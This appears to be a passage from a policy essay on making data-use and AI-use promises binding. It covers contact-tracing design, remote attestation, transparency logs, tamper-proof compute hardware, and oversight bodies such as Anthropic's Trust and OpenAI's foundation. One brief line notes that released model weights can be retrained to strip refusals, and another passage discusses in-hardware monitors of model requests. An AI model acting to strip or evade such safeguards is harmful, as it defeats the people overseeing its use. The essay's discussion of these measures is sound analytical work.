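5. Every other phone downloads the uploaded seeds, recalculates the codes and looks for matches in its own memory. If it finds enough close contact, it warns its owner.

The server only passes on the list of seeds. A seed reveals the codes for its own day and later days, but not for earlier days, because the hash function can't be reversed. Phones and the server delete everything after 14 days.

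Apple and Google built a similar system into their phones. *Dependability Engineering in Isabelle* (2021) describes it as adopting DP-3T's core principles. The system used a new, unrelated seed each day. Troncoso and colleagues recommended a new seed every two or four hours, which would have made it harder to link an infected person's codes to one another.

What the police could have learned from DP-3T's simplest version depends on what they managed to seize:

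| What the police had | What they could have learned |
|---|---|
| The central server | The codes that infected people's phones had broadcast, but no names, contacts or places |
| One unlocked phone | That other phones had been nearby on certain days, but not whose |
| Two unlocked phones | Whether they had been near each other in the past 14 days, and on which days |
| The server's list and their own Bluetooth receivers | Where an infected person's phone had passed those receivers while the person was contagious |

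The third row follows from what the phones store. Each phone keeps its own recent seeds, so the police could regenerate one phone's codes and look for them on the other. That might matter in a murder case, but the police would need both phones, and they couldn't use the system to find an unknown suspect.

In centralised designs, a health authority generates the codes, and *SpreadMeNot* (2020) points out that anyone with the authority's keys could track every registered user. TraceTogether kept its records on phones too, but Singapore's health ministry could link the codes to people, so police could use an order to obtain names.

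Germany had an app built on the Apple-Google system and a popular check-in app for restaurants called Luca. In late 2021, police in Mainz were looking for witnesses to a fatal fall and obtained the details of 21 people from Luca with the health office's help, although the law reserved the data for infection control. Luca had encrypted the details so that the restaurant and the health office had to cooperate to read them, and both cooperated. The Apple-Google system had no list of names for anyone to request.

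Designs that block harmful new uses of data usually block useful ones too, as DP-3T did. Health officials learned nothing about a contact unless the person chose to call them, so *Hansel and Gretel and the Virus* (2021) classes DP-3T as exposure notification rather than contact tracing. Epidemiologists also lost a possible source of data in May 2020, when the team removed data sharing for research, which early versions of the design had included as a secondary purpose. The team wrote that adding it back would invalidate their existing analysis of the system's privacy and security.

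Decentralisation also moved some of the risk to infected people. *Privacy-Preserving Contact Tracing* (2020) cites the cryptographer Serge Vaudenay's argument that decentralisation opened new ways to attack privacy, and also criticises DP-3T for revealing too much about infected users to the public. For example, someone who met only one person on Tuesday can work out that this person is infected if data extracted from their phone shows a match that day. A second version of DP-3T made infected people's codes harder to link and let them leave out codes from particular times, such as a Friday night, but phones had to download more data.

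### Deletion, and what a trained model keeps

DP-3T also had a kind of sunset clause, which didn't depend on a minister as Singapore's and Australia's did. Once people stopped using the app and uploading seeds, the remaining data would disappear within two weeks.

Deletion is the most reliable protection against a new use, provided that no one has kept a copy. A trained AI model can act as a partial copy. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a review by a security company, points out that models retain training data in their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Deleting the original files leaves the weights unchanged, so the model may still reproduce a passage or reveal that a person's record was among the training data.

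Researchers have developed "machine unlearning" methods to remove particular data from a trained model. But Trail of Bits notes that nobody can formally prove that unlearning worked just by asking the model questions. An inspector has to examine how the developer carried out the unlearning. A regulator who asks a chatbot for a patient's details and gets nothing back has learned fairly little about whether the data was removed.

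The surest remedy is to discard the model and train another without the data. The FTC ordered something close to this in 2021, when it made the photo app Everalbum delete face recognition models it had built from users' pictures. That is practical for a small company's face recogniser. But a developer that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a general-purpose model has a strong reason to resist, and the person asking for deletion may have contributed one conversation out of billions. A promise to delete data therefore protects people much more before a training run than after it.

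### Cloud access and released weights

How a developer supplies a model largely determines whether it can enforce limits on use later. If it runs the model on computers it controls, it can monitor customers' requests, block some of them, update its filters when it discovers a new kind of misuse, and close a customer's account. OpenAI relied on this control when it limited its agreement with the US Department of War to cloud use.

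If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines. The licence may forbid surveillance or weapons work, but the developer doesn't see the requests users send to the model and can't withdraw the copies. Users can also retrain the model to remove its refusals. If the developer finds out that someone has broken the licence, it may still sue. In practice, a developer that later regrets the release can only withhold its next model.

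Although cloud supply helps a developer hold customers to limits, customers who run released weights themselves don't have to rely on the developer's promises about their data. A hospital that runs a model on its own computers, for example, doesn't have to send patients' records to the developer, so it needn't worry that the developer will train on them.

Some arrangements fall between hosting a model and releasing its weights publicly. Anthropic's model for classified networks wasn't public, but the company couldn't see what officials typed or switch the model off, so it could monitor use little better than if it had given that customer the weights. A developer could also encrypt the weights so that they run only on approved machines with particular safeguards in place. This would keep the model from spreading without giving the developer access to the customer's work, but the developer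 would need some way to know what those machines were running.

### Proving what a distant computer is running

Remote attestation lets a distant computer check what software a server started with. When the server starts, a security chip inside it calculates a hash of the software, which serves as a fingerprint. Changing a single character of the code changes the fingerprint. The chip signs the hash with a private key that never leaves the chip, and the manufacturer certifies that key. The distant computer can then check the signature and compare the fingerprint with the expected one.

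The fullest example in everyday use is Private Cloud Compute, which Apple introduced in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for a phone. Apple couldn't keep the data encrypted throughout because the model has to read a request to answer it. Homomorphic encryption, which allows calculation on encrypted data, would solve this in principle, but Trail of Bits judged it still too slow for large models in the cloud. Apple instead promises in *Private Cloud Compute* that the servers will use personal data only to answer the request, keep none of it afterwards and never make it available to staff.

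Apple lists the fingerprint of each software release in a public log. When someone makes a request, their phone receives a selection of servers that are probably free. The phone checks each server's certificate, confirms that the fingerprint of its software is in the log, and encrypts the request so that only those servers can read it. A relay run by another company hides the phone's internet address, so an attacker who controls one server cannot steer a chosen person's requests to it.

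Much of the design also serves the first aim, because Apple left out tools its own staff could have misused. Administrators can't log in to a server remotely, even during a breakdown, and the system has no general-purpose logging. Each server replaces the keys to its data storage whenever it restarts, which makes anything left there unreadable.

*A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) explains that attestation confirms that the intended software is running, but doesn't show that the software is free of flaws or backdoors. If Apple had intended to copy every request, attestation would confirm that the copying program was in place. Outsiders therefore need to inspect the software. Apple publishes every release for this purpose and pays researchers who find serious problems.

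Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish a release after adding it to the log, so the release could handle people's requests for weeks before anyone outside Apple could examine it. The fingerprint at least prevents Apple from publishing a cleaned-up version later, because that version wouldn't match the fingerprint.

Trail of Bits called the design excellent on conventional security but noted that Apple "effectively owns the attestation keys", so a user who doubts Apple's promise has to rely on Apple's hardware to verify it. Apple partly addressed this in June 2026, when it extended the system to Google's data centres using chips from Nvidia, Intel and Google. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, components that could leak data if compromised now need attestation rooted in at least two independent suppliers. An attacker would therefore have to defeat both suppliers.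 Apple also says it keeps a ledger of all the Google hardware involved, which only allows additions. Apple said it would phase in the full set of protections over a summer preview period, so early users did not have all of them.

Other companies have taken a similar approach but give outsiders less to check. Google launched Private AI Compute in November 2025 after an external auditor had reviewed the design, and Google described further attestation and transparency as future work. Auditors can examine things that no fingerprint captures, such as how staff handle hardware, but their findings apply to the system as it was when they reviewed it, whereas a phone that checks attestation does so each time it connects.

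### A log that nobody can quietly rewrite

A transparency log is a public record that people can add to, but no one can remove or alter its entries undetected. The best-known ones record the certificates that identify websites. The technical standard for those logs, *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), notes that the same mechanism could record any kind of data. It would suit usage policies and privacy terms well because it would expose most unannounced revisions.

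The log arranges its entries in a hash tree. With four versions of a policy, it first hashes each version to get $h_1$, $h_2$, $h_3$ and $h_4$. It then hashes them in pairs, and hashes the two results together to get a single value called the root:

$$R = H\big(H(h_1 \,\|\, h_2)\,\|\,H(h_3 \,\|\, h_4)\big)$$

Here $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ joins two values end to end. (The standard also adds a marker to distinguish entries from pairs.) A reader who has the text of version 3 and wants to confirm that it is in the log can calculate $h_3$, so the log only has to supply $h_4$ and $H(h_1 \,\|\, h_2)$. If the reader combines these with $h_3$ and gets $R$, version 3 is in the log.

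The method becomes much more useful as the log grows. Imagine a shared log with 1,048,576 policy versions, perhaps about a hundred from each of 10,000 companies. That number is $2^{20}$, so the tree has 20 levels of pairing, and the log supplies one hash for each level. If a hash is 32 bytes long, the proof takes

$$20 \times 32 = 640 \text{ bytes}$$

At 20 kilobytes per policy, the full collection would take about 21 gigabytes. A reader can check one version against the whole collection with a proof about a thirtieth the size of a single policy.

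Suppose a company deletes a ban on surveillance from a version it published five years ago. The hash of that version changes, which changes the hash of its pair, and so on up all 20 levels to the root. Anyone who saved the old 32-byte root can see that it no longer matches. The root also changes when a company legitimately adds a version, but a second kind of proof can then show that the new tree contains all the old entries in their original order. For a tree of this size, that proof needs at most 21 hashes, or 672 bytes, and the company that deleted the ban couldn't produce one.

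The checks described so far rely on everyone seeing the same root. A dishonest operator could keep two logs, showing journalists one that includes the surveillance ban and a police customer one that omits it, and each log would pass every check. Laurie and colleagues warn that because of this weakness, users have to treat a log as a trusted third party. Outsiders can remedy this by comparing roots, for example by having newspapers, regulators and archives each record the one they received. In IETF's *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), a draft from an internet standards body, other parties check that a log is working correctly and add their own signatures to its root, so a dishonest operator would have to deceive or recruit them.

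A log doesn't prevent a company from openly weakening its policy or ignoring it. It also doesn't record a policy that the company never submits. Website certificates largely avoid this last problem because browsers can reject any that aren't in a log. AI policies have no equivalent safeguard, though a statute or contract could create one by stating that a change takes effect only once it is logged.

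### Hardware that accepts a rule for a fixed term

The most ambitious proposal would let a government or company give up some of its future freedom. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a report commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor. Everything going in or out of the AI chip would pass through this "guarantee processor", which could check it against a set of rules and block whatever broke them. If someone tried to open the case, the device would erase its secret keys and could also destroy the chip.

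One option Petrie and colleagues describe is a binding commitment. The owner accepts rules that it can't revoke for a fixed period, and other parties can verify that the commitment is in force. For example, a defence ministry might bind 5,000 chips for two years to running a certain model only with a particular filter. Kydland and Prescott's policymaker goes wrong because he can choose again after others have relied on him, and the ministry couldn't do that until the two years were up. Petrie and colleagues suggest that parties promise to renew well before the expiry date, so that a failure to renew would give the others some warning.

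The chips could also produce receipts that reveal very little. For example, a receipt might certify that a group of chips ran only approved models during October, without disclosing any prompts. But proving that an organisation hadn't done something on any of its chips would require receipts for all of them, including any it hadn't declared.

The complete device was still a proposal in April 2025, and according to the report, strong physical security and sophisticated verification could take several years to develop. Some of the parts exist. Researchers had already used available hardware to build a prototype that tests a model without revealing the model to the tester or the test to the developer. Apple's expanded system shows that companies can now combine attestation from several manufacturers in a large commercial service. But Apple can replace its software at any time, as long as it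 logs the new release, so the system has nothing like the fixed-term lock. The report also described US export controls as a hoped-for source of demand for such hardware, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the main rule in question.

### Who signs the updates

Every system described here needs updates, because all software has flaws, and an update can change the rules. Petrie and colleagues suggest that their chips might stop working unless the owner installs new software about every three months. Whoever signs that software decides what the chips allow. The signer could be anyone from the owner to a large group of countries. If it is the owner, the commitment is hardly binding, because the owner can rewrite it.

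An obvious answer is to restrict in advance what updates may do, as the inventor of the idea wanted. Petrie and colleagues think this is probably infeasible in early versions. Engineers would have to define a term like "backdoor" precisely enough for a chip to detect one, then write the code that enforces the definition without any errors, because no one could correct it later. The people who set the rules also might not agree to limit their own power.

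Apple has a similar power over Private Cloud Compute. It approves all the server software, wherever the servers are, and writes the iPhone software that checks the servers. In principle, it could release a phone update that skipped the check. Many researchers study iPhone updates closely and might well find the change, but only after Apple had released it. The Apple-Google contact-tracing system likewise depended on the two companies not issuing an update that made phones upload their records.

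A government may try to force a company to sign software. In 2016 the FBI obtained a court order telling Apple to write and sign software that would help it break into a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple refused, and the FBI dropped the case when it found another way in, so the courts never settled whether they could force a company to sign. Well-designed systems make such an order harder to carry out in secret, but not impossible. Requiring signatures from several independent bodies would raise $K$ further, but would also slow urgent security fixes.

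### What the hardware cannot show

Attestation can prove which program ran, but the promise usually concerns what people do with the result. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a model that searches software for security holes. The chip does the same work whether the user intends to fix the holes or exploit them. OpenAI's safety software has the same difficulty telling why an analyst is searching location records, and attesting that the software was running wouldn't remove it.

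Engineers can narrow this gap by turning some purposes into technical conditions. For instance, a server could accept only files that a court had signed, or refuse to search more than ten names a day. These conditions work where software can distinguish the forbidden use from the permitted one. A ban on bulk searches is a promising candidate, but a rule allowing searches "only for legitimate intelligence" is not. An agency that wanted to cheat could still pass the results to a system outside the controlled hardware.

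When an iPhone owner makes a request, the phone checks Apple's servers on the owner's behalf. But a person whose face or location data a police force is analysing has no device in the exchange and no opportunity to refuse. Attestation helps that person only if an inspector, a court or the developer receives the evidence and acts on it.

The developer is often a poor choice to check how customers use a system, because customers have good reasons to keep their work secret. An army won't show its supplier classified requests, and a law firm or hospital may be legally barred from sharing its own. Apple can't read the requests sent to Private Cloud Compute, so it can't look through them for misuse. Trail of Bits points out that limited logging may also stop engineers from noticing when the model's performance deteriorates. The features that enforce Apple's promise about data would therefore make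 it much harder for a developer to enforce a promise about use.

A partial solution is to put an automatic monitor inside the sealed system and attest that it is running. The supplier could then be confident that every request was being checked, without having to read any itself. But when the monitor flags something, a person still has to decide what to do. If the alert goes to the supplier, it may reveal part of a secret operation. If it goes only to the customer, the situation is much like that in Claude Gov, where officials could see the risk scores but Anthropic could not.

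## The view that someone other than the promisor should control changes

A promisor that controls changes to its own limits can loosen a sealed chip's rules by signing an update, or remove a ban from a usage policy by editing it. Supporters of this view want to give that power to someone who gains nothing from the uses a change would allow. The promisor could keep using the data or system but would need that party's consent to change the limits.

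Requiring this kind of consent is a remedy for time inconsistency, as requiring Parliament's consent was for the English Crown's loans. Central bank independence is a more familiar remedy. A government that set interest rates itself would be tempted to cut them before an election, so many countries leave rates to officials whom ministers can't easily dismiss.

Requiring consent raises $K$, but not by much if the overseer can only advise, hears about changes afterwards, or risks dismissal for refusing.

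### Anthropic's Trust and its founders' share

OpenAI's commercial arm and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, companies whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, this form permits directors to consider the public's interests but doesn't make them answerable to the public, because only stockholders can elect, remove or sue them. The form gives no legal claim to someone whose chats a company used in breach of a promise.

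Anthropic therefore created the Trust as another kind of stockholder. Its five trustees, who Anthropic says hold no equity and take no share of the profits, elect four of the seven directors. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that a company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything stockholders decide, including the election of the other three directors. If most of the founders can't agree, the share follows the public's votes. It disappears once that company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

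The Trust's majority on the board depends on one designated seat, without which it would have three directors, one short of a majority. The board's nominating committee can refuse the Trust's choice for that seat and put it to a staff vote, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese news report relaying TechCrunch. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, sits on that committee under an exemption from the usual stock exchange rule on independence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

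Anthropic's board chose the first trustees. The trustees now choose their successors in consultation with the company, as Anthropic (2026) described when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined in January. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that Cuéllar left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. This may not be improper, but a trustee who might want a job at the company has a reason to avoid opposing it.

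Outsiders have also had trouble finding out what the Trust can do. When the Trust launched, Anthropic described "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough majority of stockholders change it without the trustees' consent. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that the company had never shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a reading of the company's charter, said the trust agreement was still unpublished in early October 2026. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) made the same complaint days before the company filed to go public.

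Hardly any of the Trust's known powers concern use commitments. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the Trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. It must receive advance notice of some events, and loops gives as examples the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of a majority of the shares. Nothing public suggests that changes to the usage policy or the privacy terms also require notice. The trustees could replace directors who let a bad change through, but only after the change was made.

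### OpenAI's foundation and two attorneys general

OpenAI's non-profit board had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, and used it to dismiss Sam Altman on 17 November 2023. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and investors pressed for his return. Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* that Altman was back four days later and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board. An independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than a dispute over safety. The board had also known little about the company. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said they learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

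When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California used their authority over charities to obtain written undertakings. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the state's attorney general represents a non-profit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity". That gives people with no contract or shares an official who can act for them. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of the commercial company and appoints all its directors. The memorandum signed with the California Attorney General (2025) treats different changes differently:

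| Change | What the memorandum requires |
|---|---|
| Mission, governance guidelines or sale of the company | The foundation's written approval |
| Change of control, of the mission or of the foundation's right to appoint directors | 21 days' notice to the Attorney General before the foundation consents |
| Powers of the Safety and Security Committee | Advance notice to the Attorney General |
| Release of a model | Nothing in advance, but the committee can halt it |
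| Usage policy, privacy terms or a military contract | No specific approval or notice |

The committee belongs to the foundation and can stop a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Since it oversees "safety and security", it could perhaps object to a weapons contract, but a promise about advertising or training on chats would be much harder to fit under that heading. OpenAI made its agreement with the Department of War four months after signing the memorandum, and the memorandum didn't require the foundation's written approval for that agreement.

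On the subjects it does cover, the memorandum binds OpenAI much more firmly than a company policy would. OpenAI can't terminate it without the Attorney General's written consent, and a San Francisco court hears disputes. The state can also hire experts, at the non-profit's expense, to examine the changes that require 21 days' notice. A later attorney general could still agree to relax the memorandum.

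The foundation's independence is more doubtful because many of its directors also sit on the commercial board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that in their position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The undertakings require a few directors to serve only the foundation. These include the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, and Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026 and was one of Anthropic's first trustees. A critic quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) called the foundation's control "illusory" because the foundation had never visibly imposed its values on the business. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had fought the original plan, nevertheless judged the result substantially better than that plan.

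### DeepMind Health

A British panel had a job much closer to protecting a commitment about how data would be used. In 2015 the Royal Free, which runs hospitals in London, agreed to send identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients to DeepMind, an AI company that Google had bought the year before. DeepMind was developing Streams, an app that warns doctors when a patient may have acute kidney injury. In April 2016 New Scientist revealed how much the agreement covered, including information on HIV and abortions. DeepMind replied that it operated separately from Google and that patients' data would never be linked to Google accounts, products or services.

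That summer DeepMind Health appointed a panel of unpaid independent reviewers, chaired by the former MP Julian Huppert. They could question staff, commission their own experts and publish an annual report, but they couldn't veto anything. In June 2018 they asked how far the company could remain independent of its parent.

Five months later DeepMind announced that the Streams team would move into Google's new health division. It also disbanded the panel, saying that a structure designed for a British company was unlikely to suit a global one. The panel had no say in either decision.

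DeepMind said it was keeping its promise, because the hospitals still controlled the records and nobody would connect them with Google accounts. It may have been right under the narrow wording of the promise about linking data, which didn't cover what would happen if Google absorbed the team that handled the data. Julia Powles, a legal scholar who had studied the original agreement, saw the move as a betrayal, because DeepMind had repeatedly reassured patients that it was separate from Google.

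The hospitals had a veto, because their contracts were with DeepMind and Google needed new ones. By September 2019, five NHS trusts had signed with Google, while Yeovil District Hospital had not. But a hospital that uses an app has its own reasons to keep it running, and the patients had no say. A lawsuit brought on behalf of all 1.6 million patients failed in the Court of Appeal in December 2024, largely because their circumstances differed too much for a single claim.

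Britain's data protection regulator had more power than the panel. In July 2017 it found that the Royal Free had broken the law by supplying the records to test the app without properly informing patients. It required the hospital to correct this but imposed no fine, and Streams continued. The regulator ruled on whether the original sharing was lawful, not on whether DeepMind had to stay separate from Google.

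### Ethics panels, data trusts and regulators

Other company panels have had similar trouble. Google announced an external council on AI ethics in March 2019 and dissolved it nine days later, after employees objected to one of its members. Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had a more useful ethics board. In 2019 it advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, and the company agreed not to. Three years later Axon announced plans for a drone armed with a Taser, although most of the board had opposed even a limited trial. Nine members resigned, and Axon paused the project.

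The limit on face recognition outlasted the board that had recommended it, but only until December 2025, when police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras that compared faces with a watch list of about 7,000 people. The board members' resignations had raised the company's loss ($L$) by attracting publicity, but the members could use the threat of resigning only once.

A data trust gives the overseer legal control. The people who supply data transfer their rights over it to trustees, who decide who may use it and must act in the suppliers' interest. A company that wanted to use the data for a new purpose would have to persuade the trustees, and it couldn't dismiss them. Data trusts have mostly remained proposals. Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, suggested a related arrangement for sensor data from a planned district in Toronto, then abandoned the development in May 2020.

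UK Biobank, a charity that holds health data on half a million volunteers, comes fairly close to this in practice. It decides which researchers get access and has no business of its own to promote. Yet The Observer reported in 2023 that the charity had shared data with companies in the insurance sector, although early statements about the project had ruled out access for insurers. UK Biobank answered that the data didn't identify anyone and that volunteers had consented to health research by companies. Having trustees hold the data, rather than those who want to use it, removes one temptation, but the trustees then become promisors who need oversight themselves.

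Data protection authorities have the strongest formal powers of any of these bodies. Under the GDPR they can demand documents, enter premises, fine a company and ban a use. Italy's authority restricted ChatGPT in March 2023, and OpenAI changed its privacy information and controls before restoring the service there about four weeks later.

But an authority enforces the law, which may allow something a company promised not to do. Meta delayed training its models on Europeans' public posts in June 2024 at the Irish regulator's request, then began in May 2025 with extra safeguards and a way to opt out. Authorities also generally have no say over military or intelligence uses.

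### 23andMe's change of owner

A promise can also pass to a new promisor. 23andMe, which analysed customers' saliva to learn about their ancestry and health, filed for bankruptcy in March 2025 with genetic data on about 15 million people. It had told customers that it wouldn't share their data with insurers or employers without consent. It also said in its privacy statement that it might sell or transfer personal information in a bankruptcy, and that the statement would apply to the new owner. Few customers are likely to have read those terms, and a new owner can usually revise the privacy statement it inherits.

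American bankruptcy law provides for a consumer privacy ombudsman when a sale of customer records may conflict with a company's privacy policy. Congress added this safeguard after Toysmart, a failed toy retailer, tried in 2000 to sell customer records it had promised never to share. In its bankruptcy, 23andMe first proposed hiring its own data representative. After states objected, the court appointed Neil Richards, a privacy scholar at Washington University, as ombudsman. He could examine the bids and report to the judge, but he couldn't block a sale.

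The drug company Regeneron won the first auction with a bid of $256 million and said it would keep the existing privacy policies. In June, 27 states and the District of Columbia sued, arguing that 23andMe couldn't sell anyone's genetic data without that person's express consent. Richards also favoured asking customers first. The auction reopened, and TTAM Research Institute, a non-profit set up by 23andMe's co-founder and former chief executive, Anne Wojcicki, won with a bid of $305 million.

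Most of the states then dropped their objections, but California and a few others did not. Under the new deal, 23andMe moved the business into a new company and TTAM bought that company, so the data formally stayed with the company that held it. The judge accepted that this did not breach state genetic privacy laws and approved the sale on 27 June.

The terms were better than the old privacy statement. TTAM agreed to let customers delete their data and leave research at any time, to set up a privacy advisory board, and to transfer genetic data in any later sale only to a buyer that adopted its privacy policies. The ombudsman, the states and a rival bidder probably all helped secure these terms, but none of them secured fresh consent, so the data of customers who missed the emails went to the new owner by default. About 1.9 million people had asked 23andMe to delete their data by early June,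 and the identity of the buyer mattered much less for them.

### Employees and Project Maven

Staff can act as overseers without being appointed. Google's work on Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for analysing drone footage, became public in March 2018. Several thousand employees signed a letter saying Google should not be in the business of war, and about a dozen resigned. In June the company said it would not renew the contract, and a week later it published its list of forbidden uses for AI.

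The protest worked under favourable conditions. The contract was reportedly worth only about $9 million at first, although executives' emails suggested it could grow to $250 million a year. AI researchers were scarce and could easily find other jobs, so the immediate gain ($V$) was small compared with the loss ($L$) if some of the best left. This was also one of the few cases in which employees knew about a new use early enough to stop it.

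Those conditions have weakened. In April 2024 Google dismissed about 50 people after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government, which made protest riskier. Most staff can't see what happens on a classified network, so they may not know if there is anything to protest. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees supported Anthropic's limits in February 2026, and OpenAI strengthened its contract, but Google still signed a looser one in April. The work may also come to depend less on people who could refuse to do it. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a plan built around AI that improves AI, and if such plans succeed, a resignation will harm a company less.

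Employees don't always side with the overseer, either. OpenAI's employees helped defeat theirs in 2023, when many of them held shares that they expected to sell soon at a high price. Anthropic's staff vote on the designated director gives employees a formal role, but they can use it only to resist the Trust. Many of them also hold shares, which give them a stake in the company's growth that the trustees' terms deliberately deny to trustees.

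### When the promisor is a government

A government can often remove its overseers by changing the law or dismissing them. The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews counterterrorism programmes, including surveillance of communications, and its members can read classified material. In January 2025 the Trump administration removed the board's three Democratic members. The surveillance programmes continued, but the one remaining member was too few to open new investigations or issue official reports as a board.

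Judges are harder to remove, but as in the Pentagon dispute, they can act only once someone brings a case.

EU law protects data regulators more firmly by requiring them to be completely independent. Hungary nevertheless replaced its data protection commissioner with a new authority at the start of 2012, more than two years before his term was due to end. The EU's Court of Justice ruled this unlawful, but only in April 2014, over two years after the new authority had taken over.

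## Where these views part, and what evidence bears on them

The six views rest on different assumptions about what happens after someone breaks a promise. People who want promises to stay revisable expect customers and regulators to punish a bad change. The case for contracts assumes that a supplier's refusal makes some difference to the customer. Anyone who wants a law, a sealed chip or an outside overseer to keep a limit in place has to explain why people ten years from now should be bound by it.

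### Does breaking a promise cost enough to deter?

Singapore's disclosure about TraceTogether made many people angry. Rice Media's *Forget The TraceTogether Data* (2021), an opinion piece from the time, calls them "not only uneasy, but outraged". But in the following month there were only 350 deletion requests, about one for every 1,100 people who joined. Singaporeans were willing to object, since a petition against the programme's token had collected over 50,000 signatures within days the year before. But signing a petition carried no penalty, while leaving the programme could soon have kept them out of their workplace. Rice Media also cites a survey from before the disclosure in which 32% already doubted that the data would serve only Covid purposes. Those people had less reason to react to the disclosure because they hadn't trusted the promise in the first place.

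Users of ChatGPT could leave more easily, and some did when OpenAI announced its agreement with the Pentagon on Saturday 28 February 2026. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, gives estimates from Sensor Tower, a firm that measures app use. Americans removed the app almost four times as often that day as the day before. Daily US users fell 13% on Saturday and another 5% on Sunday. Part of this decline was probably an ordinary weekend dip, because the fall from the previous week was only 2%. Claude overtook ChatGPT in daily US downloads for the first time, but ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times larger.

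Lee's figures stop on 3 March, and evidence on how long the reaction lasted is poor. Much of it comes from QuitGPT, the boycott campaign. Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* reports the campaign's claim that more than 1.5 million people had taken action, which could mean cancelling, sharing a message or registering on a website. In June, Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026) gave a count of 700,000 pledges to cancel. That story was about political donations by OpenAI's president, so the pledges don't measure anger at the Pentagon agreement alone. Even if every pledge led to a cancellation, the total would be under 0.1% of the 810 million monthly users that Fortune (2026) cites for late 2025. Fortune also found that ChatGPT was losing ground to Google's Gemini before the agreement, so a later fall in its market share wouldn't show that the boycott had worked.

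The protest did get results, however. People demonstrated outside OpenAI's offices in San Francisco and London, as Townhall (2026) reports, and within three days the company had strengthened its wording on surveillance. Brief anger can win a concession because a company may give way before it knows whether the anger will last, but it can't protect the concession afterwards. In January 2021, WhatsApp's new privacy terms sent millions of people to rival apps such as Signal and Telegram. WhatsApp postponed the terms from February to May, then introduced them anyway, and by 2025 it had more than three billion users.

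People seem to react more strongly when the data is intimate and deletion is easy. About one in eight 23andMe customers asked the company to delete their data during its bankruptcy.

Regulators can impose a larger cost. In July 2019 the FTC announced a $5 billion penalty against Facebook, almost 20 times the largest earlier privacy penalty anywhere. One of the practices involved was a clear breach of a use commitment, in which Facebook asked people for phone numbers to secure their accounts, then let advertisers use the numbers to reach them. Researchers at Northeastern and Princeton had demonstrated this in 2018. They gave Facebook a phone number for security on a test account, then posed as advertisers and uploaded the same number, which Facebook matched to the account within weeks.

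The penalty equalled about 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue. Its share price rose when news of the settlement leaked, presumably because investors had feared worse, and its revenue grew 27% in 2019. The FTC could seek the penalty only because Facebook was already under an order from 2012. Twitter had also begun using phone numbers and email addresses collected for security to target advertising in 2013. It paid $150 million in 2022, about 5% of its advertising revenue for 2019 alone. But Twitter had stopped the practice in September 2019, two months after the Facebook penalty, and disclosed it the next month. The timing may be a coincidence, but it is some evidence that a very large fine worries other companies.

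On the whole, customers' reactions look too small and too brief to deter a large company from a profitable new use, and fines look affordable unless they approach the size of Facebook's. Better data could change that judgment. Companies know how many people cancel, delete or opt out each month after a change, and a regulator could make them publish those numbers. The gain from the new use ($V$) is harder to find out, but without it nobody can tell whether a fine was large enough.

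### Does one supplier's refusal change what is done?

In February 2026, Hegseth told Anthropic that his department "had many other vendors to choose from", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. OpenAI announced its agreement with the department within hours of Anthropic's blacklisting.

Replacing Claude took far longer. In mid-March the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to start moving away from the Anthropic products that US forces were using in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). In June Emil Michael estimated that the department had completed about two-thirds of the move, MeriTalk reported. The department missed its original target of the end of August because so many systems contained Claude, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽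 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean report relaying the BBC. In September Michael put the move at 90% complete, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). By early October the department had stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026).

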